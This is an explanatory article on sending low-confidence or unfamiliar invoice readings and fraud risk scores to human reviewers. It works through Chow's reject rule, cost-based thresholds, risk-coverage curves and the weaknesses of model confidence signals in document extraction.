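# Human review of low-confidence and out-of-distribution cases in OCR and risk scoring

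## How readings and risk scores reach a human reviewer

Optical character recognition (OCR) is software that turns an image of text into machine-readable text. Here the term also covers newer models that extract named fields from an image of a document, such as the supplier and total on an invoice. A risk score is a model's estimate of how likely a bad outcome is, such as a fraudulent payment or a loan default. Banks, payment companies and accounts departments use both to complete routine cases without human involvement, which the industry calls straight-through processing. They pass the remaining cases to a human reviewer, who decides or corrects them.

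According to *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Singapore bank OCBC, people at most financial institutions still check the fields that software extracts, and this checking makes up most of the cost of handling a document. The paper treats a single misread account number, once approved automatically, as a critical financial and compliance error. How often software misreads fields depends a good deal on the documents. Jin and colleagues regard extraction as largely solved, but Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, found that about 26% of 1,339 invoice fields were wrong, though that test used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and invoices with 55 types of field.

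Even a much lower error rate would leave many errors to catch. Suppose a firm receives 10,000 supplier invoices and 10,000 customer card payments each day. Five fields on each invoice matter for paying it (supplier, invoice number, total, due date and bank account), so the software fills in 50,000 of them daily. If 1% are wrong, the firm has 500 wrong fields a day and doesn't know which ones they are.

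### From an invoice image to named fields

An invoice arrives as a scan, a photograph or a PDF. In the older design, an OCR program first finds the words on the page and outputs each one with its position and a confidence score, a number meant to indicate how likely it is to be correct. A second program then assigns the words to fields, such as marking 1,250.00 as the total rather than the subtotal. Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, do both jobs at once. They often return a value without its position on the page, so Jin and colleagues also run ordinary OCR and search its output for each value. A value that appears nowhere on the page is probably wrong.

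The system then converts each value into a standard form. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a theoretical framework without new data, Lonkar (2026) recommends storing the printed string and its interpretation separately. For example, the system would store "1.250,00 EUR" as printed, along with the amount the accounting system will use, one thousand two hundred and fifty euros. A reviewer can then see whether the software misread a digit or misinterpreted the comma.

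Last, the system compares the confidence score with a threshold. Fields at or above the threshold go into the accounting system, and the rest go to a reviewer. The right threshold depends on how much an error costs compared with a review. The system does not refuse invoices automatically, because a supplier should still be paid when a total is smudged.

One invoice yields several confidence scores, which measure different things. For the custom models in Microsoft's document service, *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores* distinguishes word confidence, which is about whether the characters were transcribed correctly, from field confidence, which is about the position of the value. Software can transcribe a subtotal correctly but label it as the total. Microsoft therefore advises customers to check both scores, although in versions since November 2024 the field score already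 includes the word scores.

A firm must choose whether to send a reviewer only the doubtful fields or the whole invoice. Suppose it processes 10,000 invoices a day and extracts five fields from each, and each field independently has a 2% chance of falling below the confidence threshold. About 1,000 fields a day then need review. They fall on about 960 invoices, because all five fields pass on roughly 90.4% of invoices ($0.98^5$). Checking only the doubtful fields takes about 1,000 checks, while checking every field on those invoices takes about 4,800. If the firm extracted 30 fields per invoice, only about 55% of invoices would need no review ($0.98^{30}$), and reviewers would see about 4,500 a day. Doubtful fields tend to cluster on bad scans, so fewer invoices would need review than these figures suggest, but the number would still grow with each added field.

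Whole-document review is still useful because a reviewer who sees one cropped number cannot tell whether it is the total or the subtotal. Some errors also show only when fields are compared, such as when subtotal, tax and fees do not add up to the total. *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Review*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes a sample system that combines both approaches. If a field's confidence is below the threshold (AWS suggests starting at 0.8), the system puts the document in a queue, where a reviewer claims it. The reviewer sees the page beside the extracted fields, with the low-confidence ones in red, and can hide the rest.

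The confidence score has to describe whichever unit the firm routes, as Lonkar insists. If an invoice has five fields, each 99% likely to be right, and errors are independent, all five will be right only about 95% of the time.

### From a payment to a risk score

A card payment by itself provides little information beyond an amount, a time, a merchant and a card number. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes a process in which the terminal first checks the PIN, card status and balance, and simple if-then rules block blatant cases within milliseconds. For payments that pass, software adds features computed from the cardholder's history, such as average spending, the number of purchases that day and the location of earlier ones. These features form a row of numbers called the feature vector, which a model trained on past transactions turns into a probability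 of fraud.

Hand-written rules also score the same row. One example in the handbook assigns a score of 0.95 to a payment made less than an hour after another on a different continent. The most suspicious payments become alerts. A reviewer calls the cardholder, marks the payment genuine or fraudulent, and returns that label to the system. Reviewers can check only a few alerts a day, and according to the handbook, they may ignore further alerts if too many are false.

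A credit application goes through the same steps. Its row might contain income, existing debts and missed payments, and the score estimates the chance that the applicant will default.

Risk scores can be used to refuse cases automatically, as well as to accept them or send them to review. The payment company Stripe has a fraud product, Radar, that uses hundreds of factors to score payments from 0 to 99. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, Radar by default blocks payments that score 75 or above. It treats scores from 65 to 74 as elevated risk and lets those payments through, but merchants on some plans can examine them in a review queue. For those merchants, 65 to 74 is the review band, the range of scores between automatic approval and automatic refusal.

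Stripe's *Review payments* notes that Stripe has typically processed a payment before it reaches the review queue, so the reviewer chooses whether to approve or refund it. No threshold covers a payment that a technical error has prevented from being scored. Stripe's sample output shows such a payment authorised with its risk level "unknown", so an unscored payment can be authorised just as a safe one would be.

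A risk score is different from a confidence score, though the two are easy to confuse. A confidence of 0.92 on an invoice total means that the total is probably right, whereas a fraud probability of 0.92 means that the payment is probably fraudulent. A fraud probability of 0.5 may be a good estimate, because half of such payments may turn out to be fraudulent. The case goes to a reviewer because the score alone is not enough to decide what to do.

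Blocking a payment makes a system's accuracy harder to measure later, because nobody learns whether the payment was fraudulent, just as a bank never sees whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" for data in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. Stripe modifies the reported score for a small subset of payments to measure its models and collect data for new ones, which presumably lets through some payments that Radar would otherwise have blocked.

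### Three reasons for a review

A case may go to a reviewer because the model's confidence is low, because the input is unlike the model's training data (an out-of-distribution, or OOD, input), or because a business rule requires a check. Three of the firm's invoices show how one of these reasons can apply without the others.

Suppose a stationery supplier sends its usual invoice, but the scan is bad. The total is either €34 or €84, and the software assigns its reading a confidence of 0.55. The layout is familiar and the sum is trivial, so the low confidence is the only reason to send the invoice to a reviewer, who can quickly determine the total by looking at the image.

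The confidence score for a reading may well stay high on unfamiliar documents. Kumar points out that a model that faithfully transcribes OCR noise can give a high probability to a wrong answer. A new layout can also cause a confident error. For example, if a regular supplier redesigns its invoices and puts last month's balance where the total used to be, the software might return that balance as the total with a confidence of 0.97. If the print is sharp, the amount small and the bank account unchanged, only a separate measure of how familiar the document is would catch the error. Microsoft's document type confidence is one such measure, and indicates how closely a document resembles the training set.

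The last invoice comes from a long-standing supplier, in its usual layout, and every field has a confidence score of 0.99. But the bank account differs from the one on file. The software has read the account number correctly, and a better model would return the same number with more confidence. A fraudster may have sent the invoice, so a rule has to stop it and someone has to phone the supplier.

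The conditions for review are also separate for payments. An ordinary purchase that scores 70 falls in the review band but meets no other condition. A payment from a country where the firm began selling last week might score 20 because the model has seen hardly any like it. A $1,200 prepaid card payment might fit a familiar pattern and score 10, yet still need review under a custom rule. Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* gives the example of a rule that sends every prepaid payment above $1,000 to review. In practice, rules also serve as a substitute for a test of familiarity. Stripe recommends them for payments that do not fit common patterns, such as orders from a country to which the merchant seldom ships.

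Jin and colleagues combine all these kinds of evidence into a single probability that a field is correct. Their system scores whether the text is legible, whether the value sits where similar documents have it, and whether it satisfies rules such as the checksum in a bank account number. This makes sense for rules that bear on correctness, but it cannot work for the changed bank account, because the extracted value there is correct and its probability should be high. Even an arithmetic rule is ambiguous evidence. Lonkar observes that if net and tax do not add up to the gross amount, the supplier may have made the mistake.

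### Terms for measuring the arrangement

Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides without a reviewer. If the firm's software accepts 8,000 of 10,000 invoices, coverage is 80%. For payments, automatic refusals count too, so 9,700 approvals and 100 refusals out of 10,000 payments give 98% coverage. Selective risk is the error rate among the cases decided without a reviewer. If 40 of the 8,000 accepted invoices contain an error, selective risk is 0.5%. Neither figure means much without the other, since a firm could reach a selective risk near zero by automating only its ten easiest invoices. Raising the threshold never increases coverage. It usually lowers selective risk, but can raise it if the highest scores belong to mistakes.

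Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Microsoft says a field confidence of 0.95 means the prediction is likely to be correct 19 times out of 20. If a firm checks 1,000 fields with that score and finds 950 correct, the score is well calibrated at that level. If it finds only 850 correct, the score is overconfident.

AUROC measures how well the scores rank the cases. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. If three correct readings score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and two wrong ones score 0.80 and 0.40, the correct reading scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one correct and one wrong reading, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged, but scores that had been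 well calibrated would then be too low. For a risk score, each pair consists of one bad case and one good one.

Automation bias is a reviewer's tendency to follow a machine's suggestion and neglect evidence against it. Suppose reviewers enter 100 totals from the images alone and get 4 wrong, then check 100 comparable totals that the software has filled in wrongly and accept 15 of them. The difference of 11 would be a rough measure of the bias. Lonkar therefore proposes that firms count the machine errors that reviewers accept separately from those they correct, and also count the correct values that reviewers change needlessly.

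### A commercial review service

Google Cloud sold human review of documents as a product called Human-in-the-Loop. *Get started with Human-in-the-Loop* explains how to set it up for invoices. The customer creates an "Invoice Parser", the component that extracts the fields, and opens its review settings. The customer then enters reviewers' email addresses to create a pool, names one or more managers for it, and sets a confidence filter for the document or for individual fields. A threshold of 100% sends every document to a person, and the guide uses that setting for a first trial. Finally, the customer adds written instructions, chooses where to store the results and switches review on.

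Review time per page grew with the number of fields, so Google Cloud suggested limiting review to the four or five fields that matter for settling an invoice, out of thirty or more. Only one reviewer saw each document, and a customer who wanted a second check, for instance against fraud, had to feed the reviewed documents into a second processor. Invoices of more than ten pages did not go to review, so a firm that relied on the filter without knowing of this limit would have left its longest invoices unchecked.

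Google Cloud no longer offers its Human-in-the-Loop product, which it deprecated on 16 January 2024. Its *Human-in-the-Loop Overview* states that the product would be unavailable after 16 January 2025 and refers customers to partner firms. AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review* states that Amazon's counterpart, Augmented AI, is closed to new customers from 30 July 2026, but existing customers may continue to use it. Neither notice gives a reason.

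Amazon's service offered somewhat more ways to trigger a review. AWS's *Use Amazon Augmented AI with Amazon Textract* explains that a customer could send forms to reviewers when a field was missing or had low confidence, or could send a random sample. Of these triggers, only random sampling can reveal errors in fields that are present and have high confidence. The reviewers could be crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an outside vendor's staff or the customer's own employees.

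Firms that want such a workflow can build on AWS's sample system or buy from a specialist vendor such as Tungsten Automation. Tungsten's *Configure document review* explains how to have chosen reviewers check the software's low-confidence classifications of document type. This step is off by default.

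## When a review is worth its cost

In 1957, C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads characters should decline to decide. His rule compares the expected cost of an error with the cost of a review. In 1970, he published a simpler form of the rule and studied how errors fall as rejections rise. The rule works for invoice fields and card payments as well as for the printed numerals Chow had in mind.

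### Chow's reject rule

Chow's example was a machine that reads bank documents printed in magnetic ink. Each character passes a read head, which produces a varying voltage, and the machine samples that voltage at several points. Because of worn print and electrical noise, the samples rarely match the ideal signal for any character. The machine can still calculate how probable each character is if its designers know how common the characters are and how the noise behaves.

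Each outcome also has a cost. Let $w_{ij}$ be the cost of reading character $i$ as character $j$, and $w_{i0}$ the cost of rejecting it, which means passing it on for a second scan or for inspection by a person. The misreadings need not all cost the same. Chow remarks that registering a four as an asterisk may be less serious than registering it as a nine, presumably because an asterisk in the middle of an amount is obviously wrong. Given the samples $v$, the expected cost of decision $j$ is

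$$C_j(v) = \sum_i w_{ij}\,P(i \mid v),$$

where $j = 0$ stands for rejection. The machine calculates this for every character and for rejection, then takes the cheapest. No other rule has a lower average cost.

The 1970 paper covers the simpler case in which every error costs $W_e$, every rejection $W_r$ and every correct reading $W_c$. The machine then needs only the probability of its best guess, and rejects the character when that probability is below $1 - t$, where

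$$t = \frac{W_r - W_c}{W_e - W_c}.$$

If a correct reading costs nothing, $t$ is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. Each accepted character has at most a probability $t$ of being wrong, so the overall error rate cannot exceed $t$. When there are only two possible answers and both kinds of error cost the same, the best guess is at least 50% likely to be right, so a review that costs more than half as much as an error is never worth its cost.

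*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) calls this comparison the cost-loss model and applies it to a system that must either release an answer or send it to a person. If the answer has a 30% chance of being faulty, review is worthwhile when it costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not when it costs 40%.

### A field on an invoice

Suppose a wrong invoice field costs the firm €40 on average, counting wrong payments and the time it takes to sort them out. A check costs €0.60, which is one minute of a reviewer's time at €36 an hour. Let $q$ be the probability that the software has read the field correctly. Accepting the field has an expected cost of $40(1-q)$. If reviewers never make mistakes, a review costs 0.60 whatever the value of $q$, so it is cheaper when

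$$40(1-q) > 0.60, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q < 1 - \frac{0.60}{40} = 0.985.$$

The firm should therefore review a field that is 98% likely to be right. Checking 100 such fields costs €60, while the two that will be wrong would cost €80 in total if left uncorrected.

Reviewers do make mistakes, however. Lonkar allows for this with a probability $r$ that a field is still wrong after review. If an error costs $L$ and a review costs $c$, the total expected cost of reviewing is $c + rL$, and review is cheaper when

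$$q < 1 - r - \frac{c}{L}.$$

If $r$ is 1%, the threshold falls to $1 - 0.01 - 0.015 = 0.975$. The field with 98% confidence is now accepted without review, because a €0.60 review would only reduce the chance of an error from 2% to 1%, which is worth €0.40.

The threshold depends on what kind of mistakes make up the 1%. The formula assumes that 1% of reviewed fields end up wrong however good the software's reading was, which fits a reviewer who retypes the value. A reviewer who only checks the software's value might miss some errors but never change a correct reading. If this reviewer misses 1% of the errors, the threshold stays close to 98.5%, and even at 20% it is about 98.1% ($1 - 0.015/0.8$). A firm therefore needs the separate counts of reviewers' mistakes that Lonkar proposes.

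Different fields on the same invoice therefore need different thresholds. If a wrong bank account number costs €2,000, the threshold is about 98.97% with a reviewer who makes errors 1% of the time. Cheaper reviews could not raise it above 99%, because of the reviewer's own errors. If a wrong item description costs only €0.50, the formula gives a negative threshold, so the firm should never pay for a review, however poor the reading. The threshold of 0.8 that AWS suggests as a starting point would suit a field where an error costs five times as much as a review. With reviews at €0.60, that error would cost €3, which seems low for an invoice total.

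### A card payment

With a payment the firm has three choices, since it can approve, block or review. Suppose a missed fraud costs €500, blocking a genuine customer costs €25 in lost profit and goodwill, and a review costs €5. Let $p$ be the probability of fraud. The expected costs are

- approve: $500p$
- block: $25(1-p)$
- review, if the reviewer is always right: $5$

Review is better than approval when $500p > 5$, which means $p > 1\%$. It is better than blocking when $25(1-p) > 5$, which means $p < 80\%$. Review is therefore the best of the three options when $p$ is between 1% and 80%.

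Now suppose the reviewer lets through 20% of the frauds and blocks 5% of the genuine customers. The expected cost of a review becomes

$$5 + 0.20 \times 500p + 0.05 \times 25(1-p) = 6.25 + 98.75p.$$

Setting this equal to $500p$ gives a lower edge of $6.25/401.25$, or about 1.6%. Setting it equal to $25(1-p)$ gives an upper edge of $18.75/123.75$, or about 15.2%. Here are the costs in euros at several probabilities:

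| Fraud probability | Approve | Block | Review, perfect reviewer | Review, fallible reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.50 | 24.88 | 5.00 | 6.74 |
| 3% | 15.00 | 24.25 | 5.00 | 9.21 |
| 10% | 50.00 | 22.50 | 5.00 | 16.13 |
| 50% | 250.00 | 12.50 | 5.00 | 55.63 |
| 90% | 450.00 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 95.13 |

At 50%, using the fallible reviewer is much worse than having no reviewer. Half of these payments are fraudulent and the reviewer approves a fifth of those, so one review in ten ends in a €500 loss. Blocking every payment would instead annoy half the customers, at €25 each. Missed frauds account for nearly all of the shrinkage in the review band. If the reviewer caught every fraud but still blocked 5% of genuine customers, the band's upper edge would stay at about 79%. If the reviewer missed 20% of frauds but never blocked a genuine customer, it would fall to 16%. These error rates also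 vary between reviewers, so the best band depends on who is reviewing.

A review can save the most when approving and blocking have the same expected cost. Without reviewers, the firm would switch from approving to blocking where $500p = 25(1-p)$, at a fraud probability of $p = 1/21$, or about 4.8%. Either choice then has an expected cost of about €23.80, the most the firm can face if it always picks the cheaper option. Both bands contain this point. The model is least sure at 50%, but the switch would come there only if the two mistakes cost the same. If each cost €25, a perfect reviewer's band would run from 20% to 80%.

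One could also state the rule as two confidence thresholds. The firm must be 99% sure that a payment is genuine to approve it without review, but only 80% sure that it is fraudulent to block it without review. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study in environmental AI, makes the general point that when some errors are worse than others, the threshold has to depend on which class the model predicts.

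Chow's 1957 formula covers all of this because the cost of a rejection, $w_{i0}$, may depend on the true class. For the fallible reviewer, this cost is $5 + 100 = 105$ if the payment is fraudulent and $5 + 1.25 = 6.25$ if it is genuine. Some later work is less general. According to *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026), methods that train a model to defer to people assume either uncalibrated outputs or equal costs for different errors.

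The €500 is an average, but a real firm knows the amount of each payment. If the loss would be €2,000, a perfect reviewer is worth using once the probability of fraud reaches 0.25%. If the loss would be €40, this lower edge of the band rises to 12.5%. Reviewing a payment of less than €5 costs more than the fraud could. A band with fixed edges would therefore send reviewers too many small payments and too few large ones.

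### The risk–coverage curve

The cost rule picks one threshold, whereas a risk–coverage curve shows the coverage and selective risk at every possible threshold. To draw one, a firm takes cases with known answers, sorts them from most to least confident, and accepts them one at a time in that order. After each case, it plots the coverage so far on the horizontal axis and the selective risk on the vertical axis.

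Chow gives an example where such a curve can be calculated exactly, in which two characters are equally common and their signals follow bell curves of the same width. If the centres are four standard deviations apart, his formulas give the figures below for 10,000 characters. The last column uses the invoice costs of €40 per error and €0.60 per review, and assumes a perfect reviewer.

| Confidence threshold | Reviews | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk | Total cost (€) |
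|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100% | 228 | 2.28% | 9,100 |
| 90% | 680 | 93.2% | 54 | 0.58% | 2,570 |
| 95% | 1,000 | 90.0% | 31 | 0.35% | 1,840 |
| 97.5% | 1,374 | 86.3% | 18 | 0.21% | 1,530 |
| 98.5% | 1,689 | 83.1% | 12 | 0.14% | 1,480 |
| 99% | 1,965 | 80.3% | 8 | 0.10% | 1,510 |

Each row is an operating point. At the threshold of 98.5%, the software decides 83.1% of the characters and gets about one in 700 of those wrong. The cost is lowest there, as the rule predicts, and having no reviews costs six times as much. The cost changes little between 97.5% and 99%, so a firm can estimate its costs roughly without losing much, at least in this example.

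The returns on reviewing diminish quickly. The first 680 reviews remove 174 errors, about one for every four reviews, while the 315 reviews between the thresholds of 97.5% and 98.5% remove six. Chow proved that the number of errors removed per additional review, at any point on the curve, is $t$. At a threshold of 98.5%, $t$ is 0.015, so catching one more error would take about 67 more reviews. Those reviews would cost €40, the same as the error, so the firm should stop there.

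To compare two confidence scores without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the area under the risk–coverage curve, where lower is better. Suppose five readings have confidence scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40, and the third and fifth are wrong. As the firm accepts them in that order, selective risk is 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5. The average, about 0.197, is a simple estimate of the area. If both wrong readings had come last, the estimate would have been 0.13, the lowest possible with two errors in five. Other methods can also estimate the area from a handful of points, and Lonkar asks authors to state which they used.

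The area under the curve is a poor guide to what a particular firm should buy. It mixes the quality of the ranking with the accuracy of the underlying model, so a very accurate model can have a small area even if its confidence scores are useless. It also gives coverage of 20% as much weight as coverage of 85%, although no firm would install software to decide only a fifth of its invoices. When two curves cross, the curve with the larger area may well be lower at the coverage the firm wants.

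Accuracy on accepted cases can badly mislead a buyer who doesn't also know the coverage, which is the share of cases the product accepts. Suppose one product is 99.9% accurate on the fields it accepts and another is 99.5% accurate. The first has a fifth of the error rate, but if it accepts only 40% of 10,000 fields, the firm pays €160 for four errors and €3,600 for 6,000 reviews, a total of €3,760. If the second accepts 90%, the firm pays €1,800 for 45 errors and €600 for 1,000 reviews, a total of €2,400.

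*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes an early commercial neural-network system that read the amounts on several million bank cheques a day. On a test of 646 machine-printed business cheques, it read 82% correctly, misread 1% and rejected 17%. Coverage was therefore 83%, and selective risk was about 1.2%. The reported error rate of 1% is slightly lower because it is a share of all cheques, including the rejected ones.

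LeCun and colleagues also report that the bank considered such a machine economically viable if it read 50% of cheques correctly, rejected 49% and misread 1%. That machine would spare people 51 readings for every cheque it misread. If people made no errors and the machine were free, it would pay for itself only if a misread cheque cost less than 51 manual readings. At the performance in the test, the limit would be 83 manual readings.

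### When staffing fixes the number of reviews

Many firms cannot say what an error costs. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023) point out in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* that the costs often come in different units. It is hard, for example, to weigh a customer's annoyance against minutes of a reviewer's time. But a firm usually knows how many reviews its staff can do, so it can fix the coverage and minimise the selective risk. For inputs like those in the training data, Franc and colleagues show that the best solution ranks cases by the expected loss if the model decides, just as the cost rule does. Only the way of finding the cut-off differs. Chow also had a version of this in 1957, which minimised the error rate for a given rejection rate.

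In the example with two characters, staff can review only 1,000 of the 10,000 cases, which lowers the threshold from 98.5% to 95%. The last case they review has a 5% chance of being wrong, so reviewing it saves €2 on average and costs €0.60. The firm would gain by paying for more reviews, up to a total of 1,689. A fixed number of staff therefore implies a price for errors, even if nobody has set one. A firm that stops at 95% when reviews cost €0.60 is acting as though an error costs €12.

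When errors differ in cost, a high-confidence case can be more worth reviewing than a low-confidence one. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* ranks cases by expected saving, which is the probability of an error times its cost, minus the cost of the review. With $k$ reviews available, the best policy reviews the $k$ cases with the largest savings, or fewer if fewer than $k$ have a positive saving. If a review costs €0.60, a field with 97% confidence and an error cost of €400 has an expected saving of €11.40, while a field with 90% confidence and an error cost of €40 has an expected saving of €3.40. Increasing $k$ adds cases without removing any, and each added case saves no more than the one before.

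For fraud, this can reverse the order in which payments should be reviewed. With a perfect reviewer and the costs above, reviewing a payment with a fraud probability of 5% saves €18.75, because the alternative is to block it at an expected cost of €23.75. Reviewing one with a probability of 70% saves only €2.50, because blocking it has an expected cost of €7.50. A firm that blocks automatically should therefore not work through its queue from the highest score down. A firm that never blocks without a reviewer should start with the highest scores, because it would otherwise approve the 70% payment and lose €350 on average.

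Some reviews take longer than others, so Lonkar allows the limit to be set in reviewer-hours instead of as a share of cases. A firm also cannot rank a day's payments before they arrive, so in practice it sets a threshold from past volumes. The number of reviews then rises and falls with the traffic, and a busy day leaves a backlog.

### When the probabilities are wrong

All these calculations assume that the model's probabilities are accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of remote-sensing images, finds that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, if a digit classifier's stated 98% means 99.5% for a seven but only 95% for a one, a single threshold will send too many sevens to reviewers or accept too many ones without review.

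*Every pooling rule has its world* notes that a wrong probability adds cost only where the estimated and true probabilities call for different actions. Suppose the firm's invoice software gives a field a confidence of 99.9% when the true figure is 99%. With a threshold of 98.5%, the firm accepts the field either way and loses nothing. But if the software gives 99% and the true figure is 96%, the firm accepts an expected loss of €1.60 to avoid a €0.60 review.

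A firm can easily miss such mistakes if it relies on the model to estimate its own error rate. Chow showed how to calculate the error rate from the share of cases rejected at each threshold, without anyone looking for the errors. He recommended this because finding recognition errors in a large test was slow and expensive. The calculation amounts to adding up the stated chances of error on the accepted cases. If 8,000 accepted fields each have a stated confidence of 99%, it gives 80 errors. If only 96% of them are correct, there are 320 errors, and the firm will find out only by checking some of the accepted fields.

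## Measuring confidence in text read from documents

Chow's rule requires the probability that a reading is correct. Document software can estimate it from the probabilities of single characters or of the pieces of text a language model generates, from a confidence the model states in words, or from how often repeated readings agree. Jha (2026) objects in *RaV-IDP* that such scores measure how certain the model is, not whether its output matches the document. Recent tests on invoices support this objection. The models' own scores separated correct fields from incorrect ones poorly, and systems did much better when they added evidence from the page.

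### Characters and words

Like Chow's machine, a classic OCR program calculates the probability of each possible reading of a character. If it gives a smudged digit a 0.70 probability of being a 3 and a 0.28 probability of being an 8, it outputs a 3 with a confidence of 0.70.

OCR software can combine character scores into a word score in different ways, such as averaging or multiplying them. If each of the eight characters in an invoice number has a 0.99 probability of being right, the average is 0.99, but the chance that all eight are right is about 0.92 if errors are independent. A firm that treats the average as a probability will overestimate how often the whole number is right.

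Character scores depend directly on the print, so they are good for finding bad scans. Kumar trained one model on OCR evidence alone, such as the word confidence around a value and whether the value appears in the OCR text. It reached an AUROC of 0.896 on invoice fields, slightly better than the 0.880 of a model trained on a language model's token probabilities. But character scores cannot be used to detect a value in the wrong field, and text that the program skips gets no score.

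### Token probabilities

A vision-language model writes its answer as a series of tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. For each token it calculates a probability, given the image and the text so far. Developers usually take the logarithms of these probabilities and average them over the field. *Native Association* (2026), which describes a system that reads the numbers on sports players' shirts, uses the equivalent geometric mean. For a field $F$ of $k$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$, the confidence is

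$$c(F) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{k} p_i\right)^{1/k}.$$

The geometric mean keeps long fields from scoring low just because they are long, but it also hides a single doubtful token. Suppose an account number has eleven tokens, ten with a probability of 0.999 and one with 0.5. The geometric mean is 0.94, although the chance that the whole number is right is about 0.5. *Native Association* found that the type of average hardly mattered for shirt numbers of one or two tokens. For an account number, the lowest token probability would be a better warning.

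A fixed output format can distort the scores too. Software that enforces such a format removes the tokens that the format forbids and scales up the probabilities of the rest, which can make a doubtful token look certain. The shirt-number system therefore runs the finished answer through the model again without the restriction, which adds about 10% to the generation time. Commercial services that offer closed models may return token probabilities only on request, and some may not provide them.

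Kumar found that the average log-probability had an AUROC of only 0.705 on invoices. Clearly printed amounts are easy to copy, so token probabilities can be high even when the model copies the wrong amount.

### Confidence stated in words

A firm can also ask the model how sure it is. This works with any model, but the answers are of little use. Jin and colleagues had Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite give a whole-number confidence score from 0 to 100 for each value they extracted. Across three sets of documents, the scores' AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.74. Kumar got an AUROC of 0.69 with GPT-4o.

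Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared stated confidence with token probability on the same answers. Two small open models had to choose the correct dish from four options for each of 100 food photographs, which Ferdous darkened, blurred, compressed or otherwise damaged to make 19 conditions. One model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. In a pilot, the other model gave a usable confidence value in only one attempt in five.

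Token probability did much better than stated confidence for the first model. On undamaged photographs, token probability had an AUROC of 0.92 and stated confidence had 0.49, but the model got 99 of those 100 photographs right, so both figures depend on a single wrong answer. The comparison is fairer under severe glare, where the model gave 13 wrong answers and the AUROCs were 0.91 for token probability and 0.69 for stated confidence.

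The large advantage of token probability may not carry over to documents. On Kumar's invoices, token probability scored 0.705, barely above the 0.692 for stated confidence. Ferdous tested only models of about two billion parameters, and choosing among four dishes is a different task from finding the right amount among a dozen on a page.

Training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate. *VL-Calibration* (2026) found that, before such training, Qwen3-VL-4B reported high confidence in its perception whether or not that perception was correct. Training the model to report its confidence in its perception separately from its confidence in its reasoning brought its stated confidence much closer to its observed accuracy.

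### Repeated readings

If the same model reads the same page five times with some randomness switched on, the share of readings that agree can serve as a confidence score. This catches errors that vary between readings. For example, a smudged total read as €34 three times and €84 twice needs a reviewer.

Comparing repeated readings cannot catch an error that the model makes every time, because five identical wrong readings agree as fully as five correct ones. Even a model that makes the same mistake 90% of the time will make it in all five readings 59% of the time ($0.9^5$).

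Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report an extreme systematic error in *Beyond Accuracy*. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 synthetic cheques, all dated 2024, and tested it on 400 Indian cheques in a style it had not seen. It returned the same date, 06/05/2024, for all 400. They did not try repeated sampling, but the model would presumably have given the same date each time it read the same cheque.

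Agreement between readings did poorly in both invoice studies. Jin and colleagues measured AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.73 with five readings per document, lower than for stated confidence in four of their six combinations of model and dataset. They think many extraction errors are systematic. Kumar measured 0.744, slightly higher than for the other two signals, but needed five readings instead of one. Five readings also allow only a few distinct scores, so many fields tie at full agreement and no threshold can separate them.

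### Text that is not on the page

A vision-language model can make errors that look nothing like a misread digit, because it has learned which words and numbers tend to occur together and can use those patterns to fill in what the image does not show. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) argues that the same patterns lead models to correct imperfect text silently. For example, a model might transcribe the registered supplier name "Kwik Servis" as "Quick Service" and so record the wrong name.

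Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, altered characters in printed Ancient Greek and Arabic and compared five vision-language models with traditional OCR. In both languages, every vision-language model reproduced the displayed text less accurately than either traditional system. On real scans, the models also made errors that the traditional systems did not, such as endless repetition and text in the wrong script.

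Common accuracy measures can miss this, including the character error rate, which is roughly the share of characters that the software gets wrong. A page of 1,000 characters with one invented digit has an error rate of 0.1%, even if that digit is in the invoice total. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, adds that tests on clean modern scans may partly reward guessing from context, which becomes a liability on badly damaged pages.

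*Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of 400 cases from identity cards, receipts and invoices, with parts of the answer blurred or covered. The model is expected to leave a gap wherever a person could not have read the character. In the paper's examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B returned values that were not in the image, and GPT-4o did not detect that part of the text was hidden. A version of the Qwen model trained on 2,000 similar cases scored about 28 percentage points above GPT-4o on accuracy without invented text. GPT-4o had no such training, so the comparison favours the trained model, and newer models may do better without it. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn to leave gaps where it cannot read the text.

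Lonkar says software should mark a value it cannot read from the document as absent, illegible or inferred, and does not count a plausible guess as a successful reading.

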